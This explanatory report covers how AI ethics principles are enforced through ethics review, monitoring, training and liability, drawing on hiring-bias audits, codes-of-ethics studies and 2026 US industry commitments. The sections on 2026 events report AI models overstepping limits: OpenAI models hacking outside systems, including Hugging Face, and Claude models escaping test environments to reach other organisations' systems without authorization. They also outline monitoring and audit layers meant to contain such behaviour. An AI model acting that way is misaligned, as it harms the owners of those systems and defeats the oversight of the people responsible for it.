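# Enforcing AI ethics principles: ethics review, monitoring, training and legal liability

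## What AI ethics principles say and what enforcing them would involve

An AI ethics principle is a general statement of how people should build or use artificial intelligence, such as "AI should be fair". It does not specify what to do in a given case. Governments, companies, professional associations and campaign groups began to publish such principles in large numbers after 2016. Google and the German software company SAP issued theirs in 2018, and the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, appointed expert groups on the subject. Most of the resulting documents are soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct but cannot be enforced in court.

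### How far the principles agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, compared 84 guideline documents and found that they converge on core principles but differ on how to put them into practice. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; most of the others came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, non-profits and professional societies. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

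Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents under eleven principles. Five of them appeared in more than half of the documents.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
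| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |

No principle appeared in all 84, and some were rare, with dignity appearing in 13 and solidarity in 6. Later counts look similar. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews from 2018 to 2024, the largest of which covered 200 guidelines. Fairness or justice is among the leading principles in nine of the ten, although one of those nine reviews chose its four principles in advance.

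These numbers should be read with caution because documents counted under the same principle can ask for quite different things, as the right-hand column of the table shows. A call for more diverse data and a call for a right of appeal both count towards "justice and fairness". Under transparency, some issuers want developers to disclose source code, others how they use data, and others the limitations of the system. Few documents define responsibility, and those that name a responsible party variously choose developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". Proposals also varied by type of issuer: data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits as a route to transparency, while technical fixes came mostly from companies. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, also found meaningful differences between the three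 sectors. Mittelstadt argues that *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), partly because words like "fair" hide real political disagreement. Jobin and colleagues found it unclear across their whole collection who should enforce the principles.

### From "be fair" to a penalty

Enforcement here means turning a principle into specific duties, detecting breaches, identifying who is responsible and imposing a consequence. Hiring illustrates these steps well because employers and regulators were arguing about fair selection long before AI.

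Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives a thousand applications. It licenses a tool that scores each résumé and ranks the applicants, and its recruiters phone only those near the top. The company that developed the tool is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. Both have published a principle that their AI should be fair.

Someone first has to specify what duty "fair" imposes, because a hiring tool can meet one standard of fairness and fail another. "Fair" could mean that changing the name on a résumé leaves the score unchanged, that Black and White applicants get through at similar rates, or that a rejected applicant can have a person review the decision. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) instead emphasizes whether the screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal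 Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that handles workplace discrimination.

Under the EEOC's traditional "four-fifths rule", as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes it, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the majority group's rate is initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that the selection method relates to the job. If 600 of the thousand applicants are White and the tool passes 240 of them, their selection rate is 40%. If it passes 112 of the 400 Black applicants, their rate is 28%. The ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70, so the employer would have to show that the tool relates to the job. If the tool had passed 128 Black applicants, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, and the employer would not have had to do so under this test.

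So "fair" can be given a number, but whether this number should stand is now in dispute. The four-fifths rule belongs to the law of disparate impact, which concerns policies that look neutral but fall disproportionately on a protected group (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026). On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The EEOC has since moved to rescind its 1978 guidelines on employee selection. It sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, the National Law Review reported. The human-resources association SHRM points out that these moves do not bind the federal courts or remove the statutory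 basis for disparate-impact claims. An employer that had promised "fair AI" would not have had to change its promise, because the promise is compatible with having a legal duty to avoid disparate impact or having no such duty.

The next step is to detect a breach. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection, which doesn't show how the tool treated the other 999, so somebody has to tally the results by group or test the tool with matched applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used matched applications to test fourteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real US job postings and had to answer "yes" or "no" to giving each candidate a phone interview. The profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. With GPT-3.5-turbo,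 an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference, 510 pairs, is 2.12% of the total. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favor of Black-named candidates, of up to 3.01 percentage points.

Enforcing fairness requires repeated testing, because a provider that swaps the model underneath its tool may change the size of the bias or even its direction. Whether a test finds a breach also depends on the duty chosen earlier. GPT-3.5-turbo fails the name-swapping standard, but under the four-fifths rule a gap of 2.12 points is a breach only if the tool passes fewer than about 11% of the favoured group. If it passed half of them, the ratio between the two groups' pass rates would be about 0.96. Gao and colleagues tested bare models under a short instruction, not commercial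 hiring products, so their figures do not show how any employer's tool behaves. Their study shows that the method works at scale and that it needs access to the model.

Measuring actual outcomes requires data on who applied and who was selected, and one public source of comparison data may disappear. In 2026 the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to stop requiring employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

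If an audit does find a ratio of 0.70, the enforcer then has to decide who is responsible for the breach. The employer can blame the provider, the provider can blame the developer of the underlying language model, and both can blame the employer, which chose the job criteria and the cut-off. Salesforce, a business-software company, told the US government that developers like itself often make general tools and that customers are responsible for how they use them (cited in Goodman, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*). American courts are now considering the question. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes widely used screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not settle whether Workday discriminated.

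The last step is a consequence, such as damages for the rejected applicants, a fine, a lost contract or an order to stop using the tool. Goodman notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has in some cases secured the destruction of algorithms that companies had developed with unlawfully obtained data.

The principle "be fair" includes no threshold, test, responsible party or penalty, so enforcing it requires other arrangements that specify them.

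### Four mechanisms

A mechanism here is a standing arrangement that carries out part of enforcement. Lawyers distinguish *ex ante* mechanisms, such as licensing, which operate before harm occurs, from *ex post* mechanisms, such as lawsuits and penalties, which operate afterwards.

In ethics review, a committee or reviewer examines a project before launch and can approve it, require changes or reject it. Review mainly helps by turning principles into specific requirements. For example, a committee could approve a hiring tool on condition that the provider tests selection rates by race and sex before launch. Review can also catch faults that are visible in a project's documents, and it can enforce a principle by rejecting a project that violates it.

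Monitoring means checking a system and its operator after approval to detect breaches, using logs, inspections, audits and incident reports. An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An incident report records harm or near-harm and is sent to a regulator, a database or the developer. Good logs can also help identify who is responsible, for example by showing which version of a hiring tool ranked an applicant and who set the cut-off.

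Ethics training here means teaching people, not training an AI model. It can involve developers, buyers, users or reviewers, and can take place before or during a project. Training does not complete any of the other steps by itself, but it affects how well people carry them out. For example, a recruiter who has learned what a skewed shortlist looks like may report one, and a purchasing manager who knows about the four-fifths rule may ask the provider for the figures.

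Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under a fault rule such as negligence, the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless, which strict liability does not require. Liability applies after harm has occurred and determines who is responsible and what consequences they face. It also affects conduct beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for a biased tool has a reason to test it first, and because judges who decide what counted as reasonable care in effect specify duties for the next company.

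Each of the four methods therefore leaves gaps. A review committee does not see the tool's results a year after launch. An auditor who finds a bad ratio may have no power to correct it, and a court can do little until somebody brings a case with evidence.

### The accountability chain

In March 2024, the US telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published a model of how such pieces fit together. It had asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI to account, and received more than 1,400 comments. The resulting report, whose principal author was Goodman, describes accountability as "a chain of inputs linked to consequences".

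The chain starts with information, which includes documentation of the system, disclosures about it, and outside access to it. This information makes it possible to evaluate the system through methods such as audits and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). Evaluations then inform the consequences imposed through liability, regulation and the market. NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) describes this last part as attributing responsibility and determining consequences, which match the last two steps in the hiring example.

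For the hiring tool, the provider would record which model it uses, what data went into the tool and how the tool scored in tests. An auditor would use those records to calculate the selection rates. A rejected applicant could then cite the audit in a lawsuit, a regulator could open an investigation, and an employer shopping for software could buy a rival product. Without the records, the auditor would have little to examine. If the audit stayed secret, the applicant might never learn that there was anything to sue over. Goodman writes that people who suffer discrimination through AI may have a good claim in theory and never bring it, because it is hard to prove, or even recognize, that an AI system led to the harm. But disclosure alone, Goodman writes, "does not make an AI actor accountable", because somebody still has to act on what it reveals.

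The model is a diagram that NTIA based on consultation and research but did not test. It also gives little space to some of what enforcement needs. The chain has no step for specifying the duty, although auditors need criteria, and the report acknowledges that much work on evaluation standards remains. Training comes up mainly in connection with a shortage of qualified evaluators. Ethics review is not a separate step, though the report recommends independent evaluation of some high-risk systems before release.

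The chain metaphor also conflicts with the report's own advice. It implies that every link depends on the others, so one missing link spoils the whole. Yet the report encourages policymakers to consider its recommendations independently, since each would contribute something. Which view is closer to the truth depends on two questions.

One question is whether enforcing AI ethics principles takes more than one mechanism. A single strong one might be enough. For example, a provider facing strict liability for every biased ranking might set up its own reviews, tests and training courses without anyone requiring them. The alternative is to apply several mechanisms to the same system, so that one may catch what another misses.

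The other question is whether poor coordination weakens mechanisms that already exist. Coordination means passing information, duties and decisions between mechanisms, so that the findings of one affect the actions of another. When an auditor finds a ratio of 0.70, the committee that approved the hiring tool may hear of it and withdraw approval, or may keep approving the same product for other departments. Having several mechanisms could still be worthwhile in the second case, since each is another chance to catch a fault. It could also do harm if the committee approves a tool with little scrutiny because an audit will follow, and the auditor assumes the committee has already dealt with the hard questions.

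## Whether principles change behaviour on their own

The four mechanisms would be unnecessary if reading or signing a principle made people behave better. Researchers have studied whether it does by comparing AI with medicine, where ethical principles have a much longer record, and by testing whether codes of ethics change people's decisions. The promises AI companies have made to the US government since 2023 are another test.

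### The comparison with medicine

Many lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The European Commission's expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Doctors, hospitals and research committees have worked with their principles for decades, but Mittelstadt argues that the resemblance is misleadingly encouraging because medicine has four supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

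Medicine has a common aim, backed by fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in another person's interest. Doctors and patients may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to get well, and doctors are legally expected to put the patient first. A company that develops a hiring tool has no equivalent of the patient. The employer pays for the tool, the applicants suffer from its errors, and the company's managers owe their main duty to shareholders. Mittelstadt writes that under those conditions ethical decision-making becomes competitive rather than cooperative.

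Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to more specific rules. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct. The Nuremberg Code followed in 1947, after Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners. In the United States, abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study prompted the National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report on research ethics. Software engineers have codes too, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, two large professional associations, but Mittelstadt finds them short, theoretical and thin on specific advice. Developers also get less feedback than doctors do, because the harm may occur far away and often nobody can trace it to one person's decision.

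Over time, medical institutions have developed ways to turn principles into decisions. They have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents, so doctors usually follow hospital policy and seldom have to reason directly from a principle such as "justice". AI developers have to turn principles into decisions themselves. Agreeing that a system should be "fair" does not help them much, because each step from that principle to a specific threshold involves a separate choice that somebody has to justify. Researchers have devised methods for bringing values into engineering, but they have tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

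The remaining difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, but that person can keep working as a programmer because most countries don't require a licence for the job.

The weakness of this comparison is that medicine acquired all four supports together, so its history cannot show which of them made its principles effective, or how effective those principles have been. Mittelstadt concedes that they have not entirely prevented negligence. One objection is that medicine also faces commercial pressure, since private companies develop many treatments and run hospitals. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops medical institutions from putting profit ahead of patients. That reply makes the argument depend more on legal accountability and less on common purpose. If regulation can restrain a drug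 company that answers to shareholders, AI companies could perhaps do without a doctor's sense of common purpose, provided the law held them to account.

### Which differences remain in 2026

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing of models, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Staff who want to slow down and executives who want to release models are still in the competitive relationship that Mittelstadt described.

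Professional norms have changed only a little. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six leading AI companies agreed in September 2026 to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could eventually produce norms as detailed as those in medicine. But the agreement binds companies, and doesn't give individual developers a professional standard of care or a licence that can be revoked.

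Methods for putting some principles into practice have improved, as the matched-application tests by Gao and colleagues show. But the four-fifths rule came from employment law, not AI ethics, and its future is in dispute. That dispute bears out Mittelstadt's prediction that agreement on a word like "fair" would break down once somebody specified what it meant.

Legal accountability has changed most since 2019, when Mittelstadt wrote that AI development had no comparable accountability mechanisms outside areas such as data protection. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, and American courts are hearing claims against AI companies. One is a class action over an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer-fraud law and argue that OpenAI cannot use the models'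 autonomy as a defence. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Professional accountability has changed less, since a developer who ignores the ACM code in 2026 still risks little more than expulsion from the ACM.

The original argument now needs a qualification. People harmed by an AI system have a better chance of redress than in 2019, but the improvement comes from statutes and courts.

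### Why companies may prefer principles to law

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 prominent guidelines and asked whether they affect the decisions of people working on AI. Hagendorff answered "No, most often not", because ethics in general "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". A company that ignores its own guideline may damage its reputation, and a professional body may restrict a member who misbehaves, but Hagendorff considers both penalties too weak to threaten anyone. Mittelstadt adds that reputational risk matters only while the public is paying attention.

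Hagendorff also argues that this weakness is part of the appeal. By adopting guidelines, companies suggest to legislators that they can govern themselves without specific laws. If that is right, having principles could be worse than having none, because they would delay the mechanisms that might work.

Hagendorff's approach is theoretical, so the claim that guidelines rarely change decisions needs support from experiments or surveys. The claim about legislation is harder to test, since nobody can observe the laws that would have existed without the guidelines. The 21 documents fit that claim only partly. Twelve of them discuss human oversight, control or auditing, which is more than a company would need for public relations. However, only four discuss certifying AI products, only two discuss protecting whistleblowers, and the shortest, Microsoft's principles, is 75 words long.

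### An experiment with the ACM code

The ACM says it intends its code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years of experience.

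Each participant read about a fictional company that had just hired them as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven vignettes, each a short description of an ethical dilemma at work, and for each one chose between two courses of action or answered "unsure". Most came from dilemmas programmers had posted on an online forum. Two resembled well-known scandals: Volkswagen's "Dieselgate", in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and a dispute over self-driving car code that an engineer had taken home from Waymo.

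The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the eleven vignettes, among either students or professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result. The groups' answers to the two scandal vignettes, for example, differed little.

| Choice | Students shown the code | Other students | Developers shown the code | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
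| Build software that evades a test | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Download company data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

More than 40% of the experienced developers who had just seen the code of ethics said they would build the test-evading software. This suggests that reading principles is not enough on its own.

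McNamara and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a larger sample might have revealed differences. On a question that splits the control group evenly, groups of 49 and 56 give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifts answers by more than 25 percentage points. The largest gap among the professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those shown the code and 50% of the others picked the same option. That gap would be statistically significant on its own (p is about 0.02), but not after correcting for eleven comparisons. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect of the code on most decisions, but it does not rule out a modest one.

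Members of the control group had also heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a vague statement of values. It did not compare a company that has principles with one that has none.

Vignettes are also limited as evidence about conduct because they record what people say they would do with no deadline, no manager and no salary at stake. In a real office, a developer might ask a colleague, propose a compromise or delay, but the questionnaire allowed only two actions and "unsure". The participants also saw the code only once, in a company where nobody would check whether they followed it. A code might work slowly, by changing what colleagues expect of each other, or through fear of punishment, and this kind of questionnaire would detect neither effect.

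Another result suggests that knowing about a real scandal may work better than a code. When the researchers asked whether students had recognized any news stories, 19 mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them had agreed to build the test-evading software. Among the 44 who did not mention it, 12 had agreed, a significant difference (p = 0.013). The researchers did not assign students to learn about the scandal, so those who follow such news may simply be more cautious. Experiments on ethics teaching can test the idea more directly.

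### Codes that employers enforce

Research outside software is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt is more pessimistic, citing three studies of other fields as showing little effect. Both cite a 1996 study by McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield, but on opposite sides, so simply counting studies for and against may mislead. In computing, McNamara and colleagues note, a 1996 study by Harrington found that codes did little to prevent employees from abusing computer systems, and that people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

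One way to deal with such disagreement is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis of unethical decisions at work by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, distinguished between having a code and enforcing it, which single studies often fail to do. According to Mittelstadt's summary, the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and codes made a difference only where organisations had built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

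This distinction may explain much of the disagreement between individual studies. Companies that "have a code" include some that only display their values and others that investigate complaints and dismiss offenders. Whether a study finds that codes work would then depend on how many of the companies it samples enforce them. Differences in method probably contribute as well. In a laboratory, researchers show people the code minutes before they decide, whereas a survey may cover employees who last saw theirs on their first day.

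The finding about enforcement also has a weakness, because organisations choose whether to enforce their codes, and those that do may have had more honest managers and staff to begin with. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement could then come from good management generally. Where employees report both their own conduct and their employer's strictness, the same attitude could affect both answers. An experiment that assigned enforcement at random would settle the matter, but few employers would agree to leave half their offices without enforcement. Even so, the pooled evidence agrees with the ACM experiment that a code nobody enforces has no reliable effect.

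### Promises to the White House

AI companies might be an exception, because they are few, prominent and closely watched, and their chief executives have made public promises to a head of government. On 21 July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety, security and trust. They promised to test the security of their systems internally and externally, partly using independent experts, and to invest in cybersecurity, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

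Events in 2026 offer some evidence of how much the promises affected behaviour. OpenAI promised security testing in 2023, but its executives reportedly pressed for speed despite warnings from their own staff. Mascellino writes that Anthropic, another signatory, has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. These incidents do not prove that the commitments had no effect, because the companies might have tested even less without them. It is also unclear whether any company broke its promise. A commitment to test systems does not specify how thoroughly to test them or what result should stop a release, so a company that tests hastily can still claim it kept its word.

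After these incidents the US government turned to voluntary commitments again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House now lists SpaceX. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should set up what the text describes as four layers of controls and auditing. As Mascellino sets them out:

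- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

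This is far more specific than "AI should be safe". It names several bodies within each company and specifies whom they report to. But the Accord is still soft law. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and its text mentions only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding". The government announced no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports, and when Trump named the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it is one of the few agencies that might penalize a false public promise.

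The September text contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team that monitors model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
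| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene the independent board committee to review compliance |

The deadlines let outsiders check at least whether a company has hired an auditor. In early December 2026 none of them had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet them. Meeting them might achieve little. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken its word. Stan points out that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. Oddly, the companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, even though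 an auditor needs criteria to audit against.

The Accord goes some way towards specifying duties, detecting breaches and assigning responsibility, but it attaches no consequence to breaches. It also leaves the earlier enforcement steps largely to the companies, which write the standards and hire the auditor who will apply them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, although one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

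The two views are partly compatible. An auditor who finds a serious fault tells the board something it did not know, and directors may act on it for fear of a lawsuit or a scandal. But the threat of liability or publicity would then be part of the reason they acted, alongside the promise.

### What principles contribute

There is reasonable evidence that principles make other things possible. Their defenders can argue this without claiming that a document changes behaviour by itself.

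Shared vocabulary is the most modest of these benefits. Mittelstadt, though critical, accepts that AI ethics initiatives can focus public debate on a common set of issues and make developers more aware of them. In medicine the four principles gave committees and clinicians a common language for identifying questionable practices. When a hospital committee discusses "autonomy", its members know which problem they mean, though they still have to decide what a consent form should contain.

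Principles can also help employees who object to a project. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier work on business ethics which found that a code gives staff a reason to decline unethical work. An engineer who can point to the company's published commitment is in a stronger position than one who has only a personal objection. How much this helps in practice is less certain. Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018 after employees protested. Mittelstadt sees some cause for hope in the protests, but attributes such conduct to personal conviction and warns that the people involved may suffer for it. Employees at Volkswagen, and reportedly at OpenAI, objected but lacked the power to make managers listen. Volkswagen's software engineers raised objections with management but not with the authorities. The company went ahead, and researchers later attributed an estimated 59 early deaths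 in the United States to the excess pollution. OpenAI executives reportedly brushed aside staff warnings in 2026, although the company had published principles and publicly committed to security testing.

The defence is most persuasive when it concerns legislation. Principles can supply the text of later rules, and drafters have less to argue about if they start from an agreed list. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called that year's commitments "an important bridge to government action". An executive order on AI followed in October 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) presented it as building on them. In Europe, the Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines before the Commission proposed the AI Act. These sequences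 count against Hagendorff's claim that self-commitments continually discourage binding law, at least as a general rule. But the resulting rules can be fragile, as the American case shows. Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The Accord could lead to legislation or take its place. Duball and Basu report that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described it as a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that advances in technology had made an earlier congressional task force's recommendations obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The president and Congress had failed to agree on a law before anyone signed the Accord, so a continued absence of legislation would not by itself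 show that the Accord had displaced it.

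## Ethics review before development and release

A company that promises fair or safe AI usually judges for itself whether its products meet that standard. Ethics review gives part of that judgement to people outside the project team, before work starts or before launch.

### How a review works

A project must go to ethics review when it meets a condition called a trigger. In American universities, the usual trigger is research on human subjects, which must go to a research ethics board called an Institutional Review Board (IRB). According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, a system goes to the company's "sensitive uses" team if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The hiring tool from the earlier example would probably qualify, because a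 low score can keep an applicant from getting a job.

The applicant then describes the project. An IRB asks for the study's procedures and any materials that participants will see. Reviewers of a hiring tool would need other information, such as the tool's training data, its pass rates by race and sex during testing, and how a rejected job candidate can get a person to review the decision.

Reviewers vary by organization. Stanford University, which runs a separate review for AI research, assigns each proposal to at least two professors, one from the same broad field and one with a different perspective. Microsoft uses its own staff. AI conferences use the researchers who already judge a paper's technical quality.

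Reviewers can usually approve a project, return it with comments or reject it. Rejection is rare both at IRBs and in the Stanford review, according to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), so most of a review's effect has to come from the changes reviewers request. If an applicant ignores those requests, an IRB can withhold the approval researchers need to begin collecting data, Stanford's panel can hold up a grant, and conference reviewers can keep a paper out of one conference. A committee without such powers can only give advice.

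### Why research ethics boards miss most AI harms

Institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of the Belmont Report and the abuses that prompted it, and they protect the people whom researchers study. US rules require IRB approval for research about human subjects. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's do not count research about an algorithm as human subjects research, so most AI research there goes ahead without IRB review.

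Suppose a university team trains a résumé-ranking model on a public set of anonymous résumés and measures its accuracy without running an experiment on people. Employers might later adopt the model and reject qualified older workers because of it, but those workers were never the team's research subjects. An IRB may not ask about such harm even when it does review a study, because under federal guidance, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a trial of the tool by recruiters could therefore confirm that the recruiters have consented and that their data is secure, then approve the trial without asking about applicants.

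There is a case for this limit, because a board can estimate the risk of a blood test far better than the risk of an idea that strangers may use in ten years, and a board that tried to assess both might block much harmless work. But the limit leaves out the people AI systems are most likely to hurt. The IRB system also arose as a condition of public research funding, so a company that pays for its own hiring tool often won't need a board's approval.

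Some scholars have proposed widening the definition of a human subject to include people a study's results might affect. Bernstein and colleagues found that few institutions had done so, and they designed a separate review instead.

### A review tied to research money

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review covers harm to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. The review begins when researchers apply for funding from an AI institute at the university. Applicants write a statement of at least a page that describes the risks of their project, the principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that apply those principles. The organisers began requiring the principles and design decisions after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely.

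The institute first selects proposals on merit and passes them to the panel, whose members have come from departments including computer science, medicine, history and anthropology. Each panellist writes comments and rates the level of concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the rating, which the chairs use to pick the hardest cases for discussion. The panel then either clears a project or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. The institute releases no money until the process ends, but it makes the final decision on whether to fund a project that the panel opposes.

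In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond at least once, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned, most often harm to particular groups.

One of the large projects was an AI tutor. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out, who tend to be poorer. The researchers promised to test the tutor with diverse groups and to work with experts in educational equity. The panel also asked whether schools might use the tutor to replace teachers, and in response the researchers agreed to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

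The panel had less success with a project on sensing stress at work, a technology that oppressive employers could use for surveillance. It asked for specific design features to address this risk. The researchers replied with plans for protecting data, which did not cover what might happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper they published, and the panel approved the project. This promise might influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from misusing the sensor.

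Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest that "influence" often meant less than a redesign. Four could name a concrete change, including one whose team was considering reorganising its whole project around privacy. Six were too early in their projects to name one but expected the review to affect their work. Five thought it had changed nothing, and the last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

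These figures probably make the review look better than it was. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and a few participants said they had applied to this grant programme because it included an ethics review. People who have just received a grant may also speak favourably of the review they had to complete to get it. The results still show that a university can require such a review without driving researchers away, and that panellists notice risks that applicants miss.

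### Review at the point of publication

AI conferences review research at the end of a project. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading conference, required authors to add a "broader impact statement" covering the good and bad consequences of their work, but gave them only brief guidance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, cites a survey in which authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed and wanted examples.

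Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, which described consequences for privacy, jobs, the environment, efficiency and robustness with varying detail and certainty. Some also recommended ways to reduce harm. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), by Ashurst and colleagues, then compiled and analysed all 1,898 statements, comparing them by subject, country and type of employer. Both studies examined the text of the statements, so they cannot show whether writing them changed anyone's research.

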